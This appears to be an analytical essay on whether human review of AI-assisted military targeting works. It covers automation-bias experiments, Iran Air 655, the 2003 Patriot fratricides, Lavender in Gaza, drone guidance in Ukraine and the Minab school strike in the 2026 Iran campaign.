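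Asaro writes that a poorly trained operator who presses a button to approve a stream of proposed targets "may be no better than an automaton". Asaro holds the people who design and use such a system responsible for creating those conditions. This seems right, so investigators should ask who set the pace of approvals as well as who pressed the button.

The dignity argument is weakest if it requires only that a human make the decision, because a one-second approval would satisfy it. If it also requires that person to consider the life at stake, it applies to the one-second approval almost as strongly as to an autonomous weapon. Asaro's conditions for a legitimate decision are more practical. The person must have time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable for the result. An army can check whether its officers meet these conditions and test whether officers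 who meet them catch the machine's mistakes.

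## Whether human review catches machine errors

Requiring an officer to approve every strike prevents mistakes only if the officer notices when the software is wrong. Psychologists have tested whether people notice such errors, and investigators have reconstructed several cases in which crews with highly automated equipment had full authority to hold fire and at most a few minutes to decide.

### How reviewers go wrong

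Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick produced both in a simulated flight task. Volunteers helped by a usually reliable computer were more likely to miss events it failed to flag than volunteers who had no computer. Some also followed the computer's wrong instructions when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

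Improving the machine can make its user less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An officer who has approved 200 correct recommendations has little reason to check the next one closely, so halving the software's error rate may reduce the number of errors she misses by less than half.

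The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which a person rejects a machine's advice despite having good reason to follow it. Human review can therefore add errors as well as remove them. For example, an officer who has seen the software mistake a lorry for a launcher may later ignore its correct warning that a building is a school.

Reviewers also lose skill. Hawley (2017) worked with the US Army's Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist. In *Patriot Wars*, he writes that people who only monitor a machine are slower to detect an abnormal situation and take control of it. An Army general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Simulators help, but it is hard to train people for the extreme situations in which they have to intervene.

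### Experiments on identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to look. In most rounds a teammate then offered an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was well tested or still in training, and whether its opinion was correct.

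Participants changed their answers after 23% of recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. But the largest difference is only nine percentage points, and there are few people at the top of the range, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The main measure is also how often people changed their answers rather than how often they were wrong, and someone who corrects a wrong answer on good advice has used the AI well. Skill at the task made a similar difference. People who got no practice answers right switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18%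 of the time for those with a perfect score.

Kahn and colleagues measured errors directly. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task, and the researchers compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

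Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and civilians in 9.0%, counting the rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from a well-tested adviser and 4.6% from one still in training, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Neither group treated AI and human advisers very differently, so some of what looks like automation bias may be an ordinary willingness to take advice.

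The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and concludes that both groups were more inclined to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. These figures are probably too high. The totals are close to the number of easy rounds in which an AI gave any advice, which suggests that they include rounds where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly and kept her answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected its advice.

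It is not clear why the cadets did better. West Point selects its students as well as training them, fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and the civilians had done the task three years earlier. Cadets also scored 77% in practice, while the civilians scored 52%, barely better than chance. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference.

Neither experiment shows how a trained crew would behave in combat. Nobody's life depended on the answers, and participants worked alone, without a superior waiting for a decision. They also used the AI for only a few minutes, whereas complacency builds up over months of reliable service. Real crews may do worse for these reasons, but they also know their equipment and can often ask for more information. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a target list usually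 sees the machine's answer first, which makes an independent judgment harder.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, the cruiser in Arkin's example, was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighter jets also used. Seven minutes later the ship's missiles destroyed the airliner. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that tracks many aircraft at once and helps the crew aim weapons at them.

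Kahn and colleagues present the case as algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contradicts them. In his endorsement, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, which was "still a matter for human judgment". The system correctly measured the aircraft's position and altitude, and the crew had to work out what kind of aircraft it was.

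The crew made two main mistakes. First, an operator checking the aircraft's identification signal received a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had pointed the device at the airport, and it stayed pointed there as the airliner flew away, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Second, 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, a crewman began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen showed it climbing. The senior air-defence officer passed the report to the captain without checking the screen in front of him. He later said of the men who had given it, "I had no reason to doubt them." Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, but investigators could not establish whether they had concluded this independently.

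The equipment made the second mistake easier. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, traces the problem to the 1970s, when Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer RCA, argued that the display should show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Aegis went to sea without this feature, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads or on paper during battle. The captain's large screens did not show current altitude. Aegis may also have reassigned the airliner's track number without alerting anyone. In one reconstruction, a crew member asked about the old number after the system had given it to an American aircraft landing on a distant carrier. That would explain the reports of a descent.

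Officials disagreed about how much those reports mattered. Crowe thought they were unlikely to have been decisive, because the captain had less than five minutes to decide, his ship was in a gun battle, and the aircraft was approaching without answering warnings. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report might have been pivotal. David Carlson, the captain of a nearby frigate, later wrote that he had judged the aircraft no threat. He was about 18 miles away and was not fighting gunboats, so he had less reason to expect an attack.

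### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human on the loop. Hawley writes that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly objects fly. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties over Iraq while Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles. It judged at least eight of those engagements successful. But with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very low rate of misidentification could kill allied crews. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war were against friendly aircraft.

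The first aircraft shot down was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The aircraft's "friend or foe" transponder was not working, although it seemed normal to the two men on board. The battery lacked its usual communications equipment, and its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Defence minister Caplin (2004) told the British parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the British inquiry named the computer's classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training as key factors.

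Commanders then tried to add a human check by leaving batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody had taken a second look. On 2 April radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that a battery in automatic mode would fire as soon as its launchers were ready. A missile flew towards the false target, used its own seeker to lock on to a US Navy F/A-18, and killed the pilot.

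The three cases involve different combinations of faults:

| | Error in the machine's output | Human error | Design or organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | None in the radar data | Reported a descent that the screens contradicted; a senior officer did not check | No indicator of climb or descent; an identification device that operators had to readjust by hand |
| Tornado | Classified an aircraft as a missile | Accepted the classification | Broad criteria; poor communications; training that encouraged trust |
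| F/A-18 | Reported a missile that did not exist | Gave an order without realising its effect | One action both prepared the launchers and allowed them to fire |

The board found that Patriot's mostly automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace full of friendly aircraft. A spokesman for Raytheon, which builds Patriot, told SpaceNews that the board's report confirmed that the system had performed as designed, but a system can do that and still be badly designed. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

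Hawley and Ding disagree about how much difference better crews would have made. Hawley emphasizes training. The Army had shortened it after the 1991 Gulf War, taught rote drills and told crews to trust the system without question. He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Ding replies that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule Patriot's classifications. He points out that testers had already found Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had fixed the fault or covered it in training.

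Hawley has the better case on the F/A-18, because an officer who understood the automatic mode would not have given that order. Ding is more convincing on the Tornado. Its transponder sent no friendly reply and the battery was poorly connected to other units, so even a skilled crew would have had little evidence that the computer was wrong.

### Who takes the blame

An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and a product of hindsight. The crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

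The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, and the operator of an automated system may similarly absorb blame and protect its designers and managers. Ding found a similar imbalance in the official report on Flight 655, which refers to the captain more than 70 times in 153 pages and never mentions RCA.

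Blaming operators is unfair to them and can leave the cause in place. If investigators decide that an officer should have been more alert, the Army may replace the officer without changing the switch. After 2003 the Army did add checks on decisions to fire and teach trainees to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

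But a designer's mistake does not excuse every operator. The air-defence officer on the Vincennes had the correct altitude on a screen in front of him and could have checked it in a moment. A fair inquiry would ask whether a competent person in the same seat could have found the error in the time available. Such a person could probably have caught the altitude error, but it is much less clear that they could have caught the mistake about the aircraft's identity.

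### A list of 1,000 targets

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. One reviewer spends 20 seconds on each target, roughly the time some Israeli officers reported spending on targets in Gaza, and catches 10% of the errors. Another spends ten minutes on each target and catches 80%. Neither rejects any correct target.

| | Quick review | Careful review |
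|---|---|---|
| Time per target | 20 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Total time | About 5.6 hours | About 167 hours |
| Wrong targets caught | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong targets approved | 90 | 20 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 9.1% | 2.2% |

Both reviewers have formally approved every target, so a record of approvals would look the same in each case. The careful review takes about 161 hours longer and catches 70 more errors, or 2.3 hours of work for each wrong strike avoided. Twenty-one officers could finish the careful review in one eight-hour day. That is a modest amount of work for planned attacks on buildings, but no staff could spend ten minutes reviewing a rocket that will land in one minute.

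Careful reviewers may also reject correct targets. If they refused 10% of the 900 correct targets, the army would lose 90 of them. Some of those might be launchers that later kill people, so an army has to measure wrongful refusals as well as wrongful approvals.

The extra time in the example would improve checking only if the reviewer could find evidence of an error. Suppose a suspected fighter gives his phone to his brother, and the software then treats the brother as the fighter. The file shows the phone's location, its past contacts and a high score. All of these may be accurate, but none shows that the phone has changed hands, so an officer could study the file for hours and still approve the strike.

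The number of errors a reviewer can catch depends on two proportions:

errors caught = total errors × share that her evidence can reveal × share of those that she notices

Suppose an analyst is reviewing software output that contains 100 errors, and the software's own file reveals 30 of them. If she notices 90% of those, she catches 27, and even a perfect reviewer could catch only 30. If she also has recent video and a report from a source the software did not use, and together these reveal 90 of the errors, she catches 81 at the same rate. A second source has to be independent to have this effect. If another analyst has read the same file, his agreement adds little evidence, just as several displays fed by one faulty computer added little to a nuclear warning.

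### Whether oversight rules do harm

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring human review can make matters worse. Many laws let civilian officials use algorithms to inform decisions about matters such as bail and welfare, on condition that a person oversees the result. Green observes that lawmakers have rarely examined whether such oversight works. If people cannot do it as intended, he writes, the rules have "the perverse effect of alleviating scrutiny" without fixing the algorithm. Officials can adopt a flawed system because someone will check it, and blame that person when the system fails.

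The argument also applies to targeting, where a defence ministry that promises human approval of every strike may face fewer questions about its software's error rate. On the quick reviewer's figures, human review would remove only ten of the 100 wrong targets. The public might be better informed if the ministry said that nobody was effectively checking the list, because people would then ask how often the software was wrong.

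Supporters of human review can reply that Green's evidence counts only against bad review. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did. The American officers who received false nuclear warnings in 1979 and 1980 rejected them within minutes because they could check sensors that the fault had not affected. Without a reviewer, nobody could catch errors that the designers had not foreseen. Better training, more time and independent evidence could raise the share of errors that people catch.

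This reply is right about what is possible, but it does not show that any particular army has met those conditions. Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency must produce evidence that its proposed oversight works before it adopts the algorithm. An army could do this by giving officers realistic files that include known errors and counting how many they catch. It would have to test them at the pace of a real operation, because the catch rate at ten minutes per target is a poor predictor of the rate at 20 seconds.

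For some weapons, no such test could succeed. Hawley supports a high degree of automation against a mass missile attack because operators who tried to judge each engagement could not keep up. Requiring a crew member to press a button for every shot would give the army someone to blame without providing effective review. The army would do better to limit in advance where the system may fire and at what, as with the warship's anti-missile gun.

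## Human review in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

No army is known to have published figures on how often its reviewers catch wrong targets in wartime. Outsiders rely on official statements, a few named witnesses, leaks and inquiries, some of which are much easier to check than others. The human role also differs in each war. In Gaza, Israeli officers approved names and buildings that software had proposed. In Ukraine, pilots steer drones until the radio link fails. In the American campaign against Iran, staff approved targets that other people had sometimes chosen years earlier.

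### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel began bombing Gaza after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Two Israeli news outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, described a system called Gospel that November and another called Lavender in April 2024. In the April article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Yuval Abraham explains that Gospel marks buildings that the army claims militants use, while Lavender marks people. The military had written about Gospel in its own publications, but most public information about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers whom Abraham did not name.

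According to those officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It had learned from data on known members and looked for people with similar habits, such as sharing a messaging group with a militant or often changing phones. Nover reports in *Israel's lethal AI* that the Guardian, which published the same officers' accounts, put the number of people marked at 37,000.

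The officers said about 10% of the names were errors. That figure came from checking a few hundred names by hand against the army's other intelligence. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. They included police and rescue workers, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. The error rate does not count relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on correctly identified militants.

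One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure it was a man, according to an extract published by Longreads (2024). That check catches an error only if the software has marked a woman, so however long the officer spends on it, it cannot show that the software has wrongly marked a policeman or a man with his brother's old phone.

Another unnamed officer had told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation. Whether it is feasible depends on staffing and on how fast an army wants to strike. Reviewing 37,000 names for ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, which 100 officers could finish in eight working days. Shortly before each strike, they would also have had to check where the man was and who was with him.

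The Israeli military disputes much of this. It denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) summarised the military's position, which is that the computer's output is only advisory and people still make the key decisions.

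These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The military described its procedure and the officers described what they did, and an army can require an independent examination that its officers complete in 20 seconds. But the 20-second figure comes from one officer describing his own habit, not from a measured average. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the Royal United Services Institute in London, argues that the evidence suggests Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems. Records of how long officers spent on each target, and how many targets they rejected, would settle much of the argument.

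In the officers' accounts, people made some of the most lethal choices. The officers said the army preferred to bomb alleged militants at home, usually at night with their families present, because the men were easier to find there, and that it mostly used unguided bombs on junior ones. Two officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. If that is true, commanders had set the acceptable ratio of civilian harm to military advantage in advance, and a reviewer could follow the rules without judging whether each strike was proportionate. The military replied that it assesses the expected harm of each strike individually. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the press placed the two systems at the centre of an overly permissive air campaign, but the campaign would have been just as permissive if Lavender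 had been perfectly accurate.

Israel also used software that could have spared civilians. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a tool that used mobile-phone signals to estimate how many people remained in each part of Gaza after evacuation orders. An officer who sees that a block is still full can delay a strike or choose a smaller bomb. Human Rights Watch doubted that the location data were accurate enough for military decisions. A likely and dangerous error is that a crowded block looks empty because people have no electricity to charge their phones. No public figures show how many strikes the tool stopped or how often it was wrong.

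### Drones that lose their pilots in Ukraine

In Ukraine the machine takes over much later. Most small attack drones carry a camera and a radio, and the pilot needs video from the drone and a way to send it commands. A jammer near the target drowns out the commands with noise on the same frequency. It does not have to be powerful, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance:

jammer's strength ÷ pilot's strength = (jammer's power ÷ pilot's power) × (pilot's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

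Both strengths are measured at the drone. If the pilot is ten kilometres away and the jammer is 100 metres away, the distances alone give the jammer an advantage of 10,000 to one. Even with a thousandth of the pilot's power, the jammer's signal would be ten times stronger. Directional antennas and radios that change frequency can alter these figures, but the drone is still most exposed to jamming just before it hits. The pilot often loses the video then too, because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends.

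Engineers on both sides have responded with software for the last part of the flight. The pilot finds a vehicle, marks it on the screen and confirms the attack. The software stores the vehicle's appearance, finds the vehicle in each frame and steers towards it, with or without a radio link. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%.

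The pilot has still made the main decision. He has seen this particular vehicle, judged it to be military and looked at what is around it, so under the US definitions the drone is semi-autonomous. But once the link fails, he can't call off the attack. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds. In that time a civilian car could pull up beside the target, soldiers could climb out with their hands raised, or the software could start following a different vehicle. This loss of control is not new, since an artillery shell can spend longer than that in the air and nobody can recall it either.

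An army can avoid even this despite jamming. Both sides also fly drones that unspool a thin glass fibre behind them. The fibre carries the video and commands, and radio jammers cannot affect it, so the pilot can turn the drone away until the last moment. But the fibre adds weight, can snag or break, and limits how far the drone can go.

A drone that searches for its own target leaves much less to the pilot. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, the Ukrainian company Saker claimed in 2023 to have fielded one, the Saker Scout, and company officials said it had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. The company said its software could recognise 64 types of Russian military object. These claims come from the manufacturer, and no independent investigator is known to have confirmed the attacks.

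Andrew Kramer reported in The New York Times in August 2026 that a drone guided entirely by AI had killed three Ukrainians. Guidance and target selection are separate tasks, but journalists and companies often use "AI drone" for either. An investigator judging how much control people had over an attack would need to know whether anyone saw the target before the software took over.

### Maven in the Iran campaign

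The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The American operation, Epic Fury, lasted nearly six weeks. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 in the first week. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, called this nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003.

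The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, helped organise the strikes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials as saying that the Pentagon used it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Maven combines satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports in one program, where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. It can propose and rank targets, and suggest munitions and fuel loads. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes it as cutting hours or days of work to minutes.

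Maven also uses commercial language models, including Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, was then in open dispute with the Department of Defense. According to Albergotti, Claude scans documents and summarises the relevant parts. IBTimes UK's *US at Fault for Bombing Iran School* cites a Washington Post report that Claude and Maven had become integral to targeting support in real time. Neither account describes a language model deciding what to strike, and Albergotti wrote in March that the models could not yet do so. But a summary can affect a decision without recommending anything. If a model left out the one line in a file that mentioned a school, an officer who read only the summary would not know to ask about it. Nobody has reported that this happened in Iran.

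A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. People may have spent more or less time than that deciding on each target, because many teams worked at once and many targets came from lists that staff had compiled over decades. The military has not published the actual review times. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* quotes Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, on whether a person always approves the strikes: "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it."

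### The school in Minab

At about 10.45 on the first morning, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Early reports said at least 175 people had died. The local prosecutor's final count is 156, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

The building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard base next door. Between 2013 and 2016, according to the law and policy journal Just Security, the Iranians put up a fence, took down watchtowers, opened three public entrances, and painted the walls blue and pink. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as part of the base in its data, and officers at Central Command reportedly turned those data into coordinates without comparing them with recent images. The New York Times (2026) first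 reported the outline on 11 March, citing officials and others who knew the preliminary findings of the military's inquiry. President Trump had said that Iran was responsible.

Later reports, nearly all from unnamed sources, describe several missed chances to find the error:

- An intelligence analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but the remark was missed and American intelligence systems were not connected to each other, Bloomberg reported in an article summarised by the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az (2026).
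- Three people told CNN that staff had ignored repeated warnings to verify old intelligence again. The warnings appeared in the targeting platform itself, and the reason given was expediency. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays their account.
- Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike, former officers told Albergotti. If something had seemed odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did.
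- The school was easy to find online, and even appeared in Iranian business listings.

Accounts differ on AI's part in this. Albergotti's sources, some of them former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and maintain target lists. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since it can take in far more information than human reviewers. Six months later, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review to describe its contents. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the review found that flawed intelligence, outdated images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed, though the headline mentions only AI.

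Both accounts may be right. People had put the building on the list long before the war and failed to correct the entry. During the war, staff may have relied on Maven for work that analysts used to do more slowly, and so missed a chance to notice the error. On the public evidence, outdated data is the best-established cause of the strike, followed closely by human failure to check the data. Overreliance on AI is also plausible, but that claim rests on officials' descriptions of an unpublished report. No public account shows that software chose the school by itself or mistook it for a barracks.

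The reported warnings make it harder to blame the Minab strike simply on automation bias. If CNN's sources are right, the software correctly flagged the intelligence as old, and people overruled it. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that the error was preventable, because planners can set such platforms to flag old data and require newer images. The warnings are also the closest thing to evidence from the Iran campaign that AI can protect civilians, although in this case the protection failed. Nobody has published a count of strikes that such warnings stopped, and those would attract much less attention than Minab.

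A UN fact-finding mission reached the harshest conclusion, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). It concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building, and rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had hit it by accident. That is compatible with planners believing that the building was military. The mission also thought that anyone could have recognised the building as a school and, as Crust News quotes it, that leaving the targeting data out of date "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department dismissed the report as not credible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law requires whether the mistake is in software or on paper.

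### The hearing of September 2026

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). They apparently spoke at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that can investigate but cannot write laws. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts.

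Their warning fits both Gaza and Minab, though for different reasons. The officers' accounts of Lavender describe approval that was too quick to mean much. At Minab the reviewers may have had a day or two, but their review still did not save the school.

| | Lavender in Gaza | Drones in Ukraine that finish an attack alone | The Minab strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | About 20 seconds, according to one unnamed officer; the military has given no figure | As long as the pilot has video; none after the link fails | Normally a review 24 to 48 hours before the strike; the actual time is unknown |
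| Independent evidence | Required by the military's rules; almost none in the check the officer described | The pilot's own view of the target | Recent images, an analyst's note and web pages, apparently not used |
| Power to refuse | Officers could reject a name, but reportedly had general approval to accept Lavender's list | Full until the link fails, then none | Lawyers and reviewers could remove a target |
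| Later accountability | No published review of the system's errors | Video may show what the pilot chose; no routine public reporting | A military report, still unreleased; a UN report, which Washington rejects |

The pilot in Ukraine may have the least time of the three but be in the best position to judge, because he can see what he is about to destroy. He can be wrong about who is inside a vehicle, but he will not attack a building on the basis of what stood there ten years earlier. The reviewers of the Minab target had more time, but apparently relied on the same old description as the people who had proposed it. A recent photograph might have helped more than additional reviewers.

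Officers also need to be able to reject targets in practice, but each rejection slows an operation whose commanders are counting targets. If "expediency" was the reason for ignoring the warnings about old data, somebody thought the delay would be worse than the risk. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, told Albergotti that armies risk relying too much on machine outputs and "short-circuiting critical human review". The officials cited by Bloomberg also listed staffing cuts among the causes, and such cuts can leave nobody free to act on a warning.

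Accountability has been weakest for the Minab strike, the case that could teach the most about human review. Top Pentagon officials said they had given the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. Lawmakers said he had submitted a first version in April and Central Command had held on to it since, according to a CNN report carried by the local television station KEYT. Another CNN report quoted an unnamed official who said that "there was no detailed analysis conducted" and that Central Command had blocked others from looking into the strike. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported demands in Congress for the findings. In October, Crust News relayed a Bloomberg report that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the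 earliest. No release is known to have followed. Without the report, nobody outside the government can tell who saw the warnings about old data, how long they had to respond, or whether anyone could have stopped the strike without a superior's permission.

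## Whether competition and speed will push people out

A government that intends to keep people in charge of its weapons can still fear losing to an enemy that acts faster. If every government has this fear, all of them may hand decisions to machines even though none wanted to. This is more likely where speed matters more, and speed matters far more in stopping an incoming missile than in deciding whether to go to war.

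### The decision cycle

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who served in the Korean War, described combat as a cycle that each side repeats: observe, orient (work out what the observations mean), decide and act. The side that completes the cycle sooner changes the situation while its opponent is still reacting to the old one. Hudson Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and Future Warfare* retells the case that inspired him. American F-86 fighters beat Soviet-made MiG-15s that climbed better and had stronger guns, partly because American pilots could see in all directions and so decide sooner. Many American pilots were also better trained, so the case supports the theory less than it seems to.

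The same article calls decision speed the most important factor in war but also describes a failure that counts against this. In the late 1990s, American planners expected computer networks to let commanders decide so quickly that they would win overwhelmingly. But in Iraq and Afghanistan, headquarters collected more reports than their staff could process. AI can sort such reports, but commanders would not have learned how to end an insurgency from faster sorting.

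Saving time also helps only if it lets an army meet a deadline it would otherwise miss. Suppose a mobile launcher stays in one place for ten minutes. An army needs four minutes to find it, four to identify it, one for an officer to approve the strike and three for the missile to arrive. The total is 12 minutes, so the missile comes too late. Removing the officer cuts the total to 11, which is still too late. Software that identifies the launcher in one minute cuts it to nine, even if the officer still approves the strike. Removing her as well would save another minute, but the missile would already arrive in time.

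Approval is therefore often not the step that slows an army down. It becomes the slow step when the total time is very close to the deadline, or when a few officers have to approve hundreds of targets that appear at once.

### A flash crash with weapons

Paul Scharre worries about what happens when two fast systems meet. *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) presents his comparison with the stock market, where trading programs react to prices and to each other within microseconds. On 6 May 2010, the main American share index fell by about 9%, more than half of it within minutes, and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. Many programs had each followed a reasonable rule, such as selling when prices fall, and each sale set off others, producing a crash that nobody had programmed.

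In a "flash war", a drone on patrol might treat a rival's sharp turn as an attack and fire. The rival's system returns fire and calls in more drones, and both sides suffer losses before any commander knows how the fighting began. Kissinger feared a similar cycle, in which each side automates because the other has.

Scharre points out that regulators can halt trading when prices move too fast, but war has no equivalent authority that can pause both armies. In 2010 an exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and the price stopped falling. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, whereas deaths in battle cannot be reversed.

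But wars also have limits on their speed that markets lack. A trading program can sell shares on another continent instantly, but a drone has to fly to its target and soon runs out of ammunition. It cannot send a distant fleet into battle unless somebody has connected the two. A clash between drones might destroy both patrols in five minutes and then stop because nothing else was within reach. The governments would then have hours to decide what to do next. Those hours would be dangerous, since each side would have its own account of who fired first, but people would be making the decisions.

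The comparison fits cyber operations best, because software can attack other software almost instantly and copy itself at no cost. It fits nuclear war worst, although the Hudson Institute stretches the term "flash war" to cover machines that start wars or launch nuclear missiles at a moment's notice. That could happen only if a government had connected its strategic forces to such a system. No flash war is known to have occurred, so the argument describes a way wars could start but gives little basis for estimating how often that would happen.

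### Two games

Two simple games show when rivals would delegate against their own wishes. Armies A and B each choose either restraint, where a person approves each attack, or delegation, where machines attack without approval. Higher numbers are better, and A's number comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B is restrained | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A is restrained | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

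If B holds back, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by holding back. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by holding back. Delegating is better for A in both cases, and B is in the same position. So both delegate and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Trust doesn't help, because an army that was certain its rival would hold back would still gain by delegating.

| Assurance game | B is restrained | B delegates |
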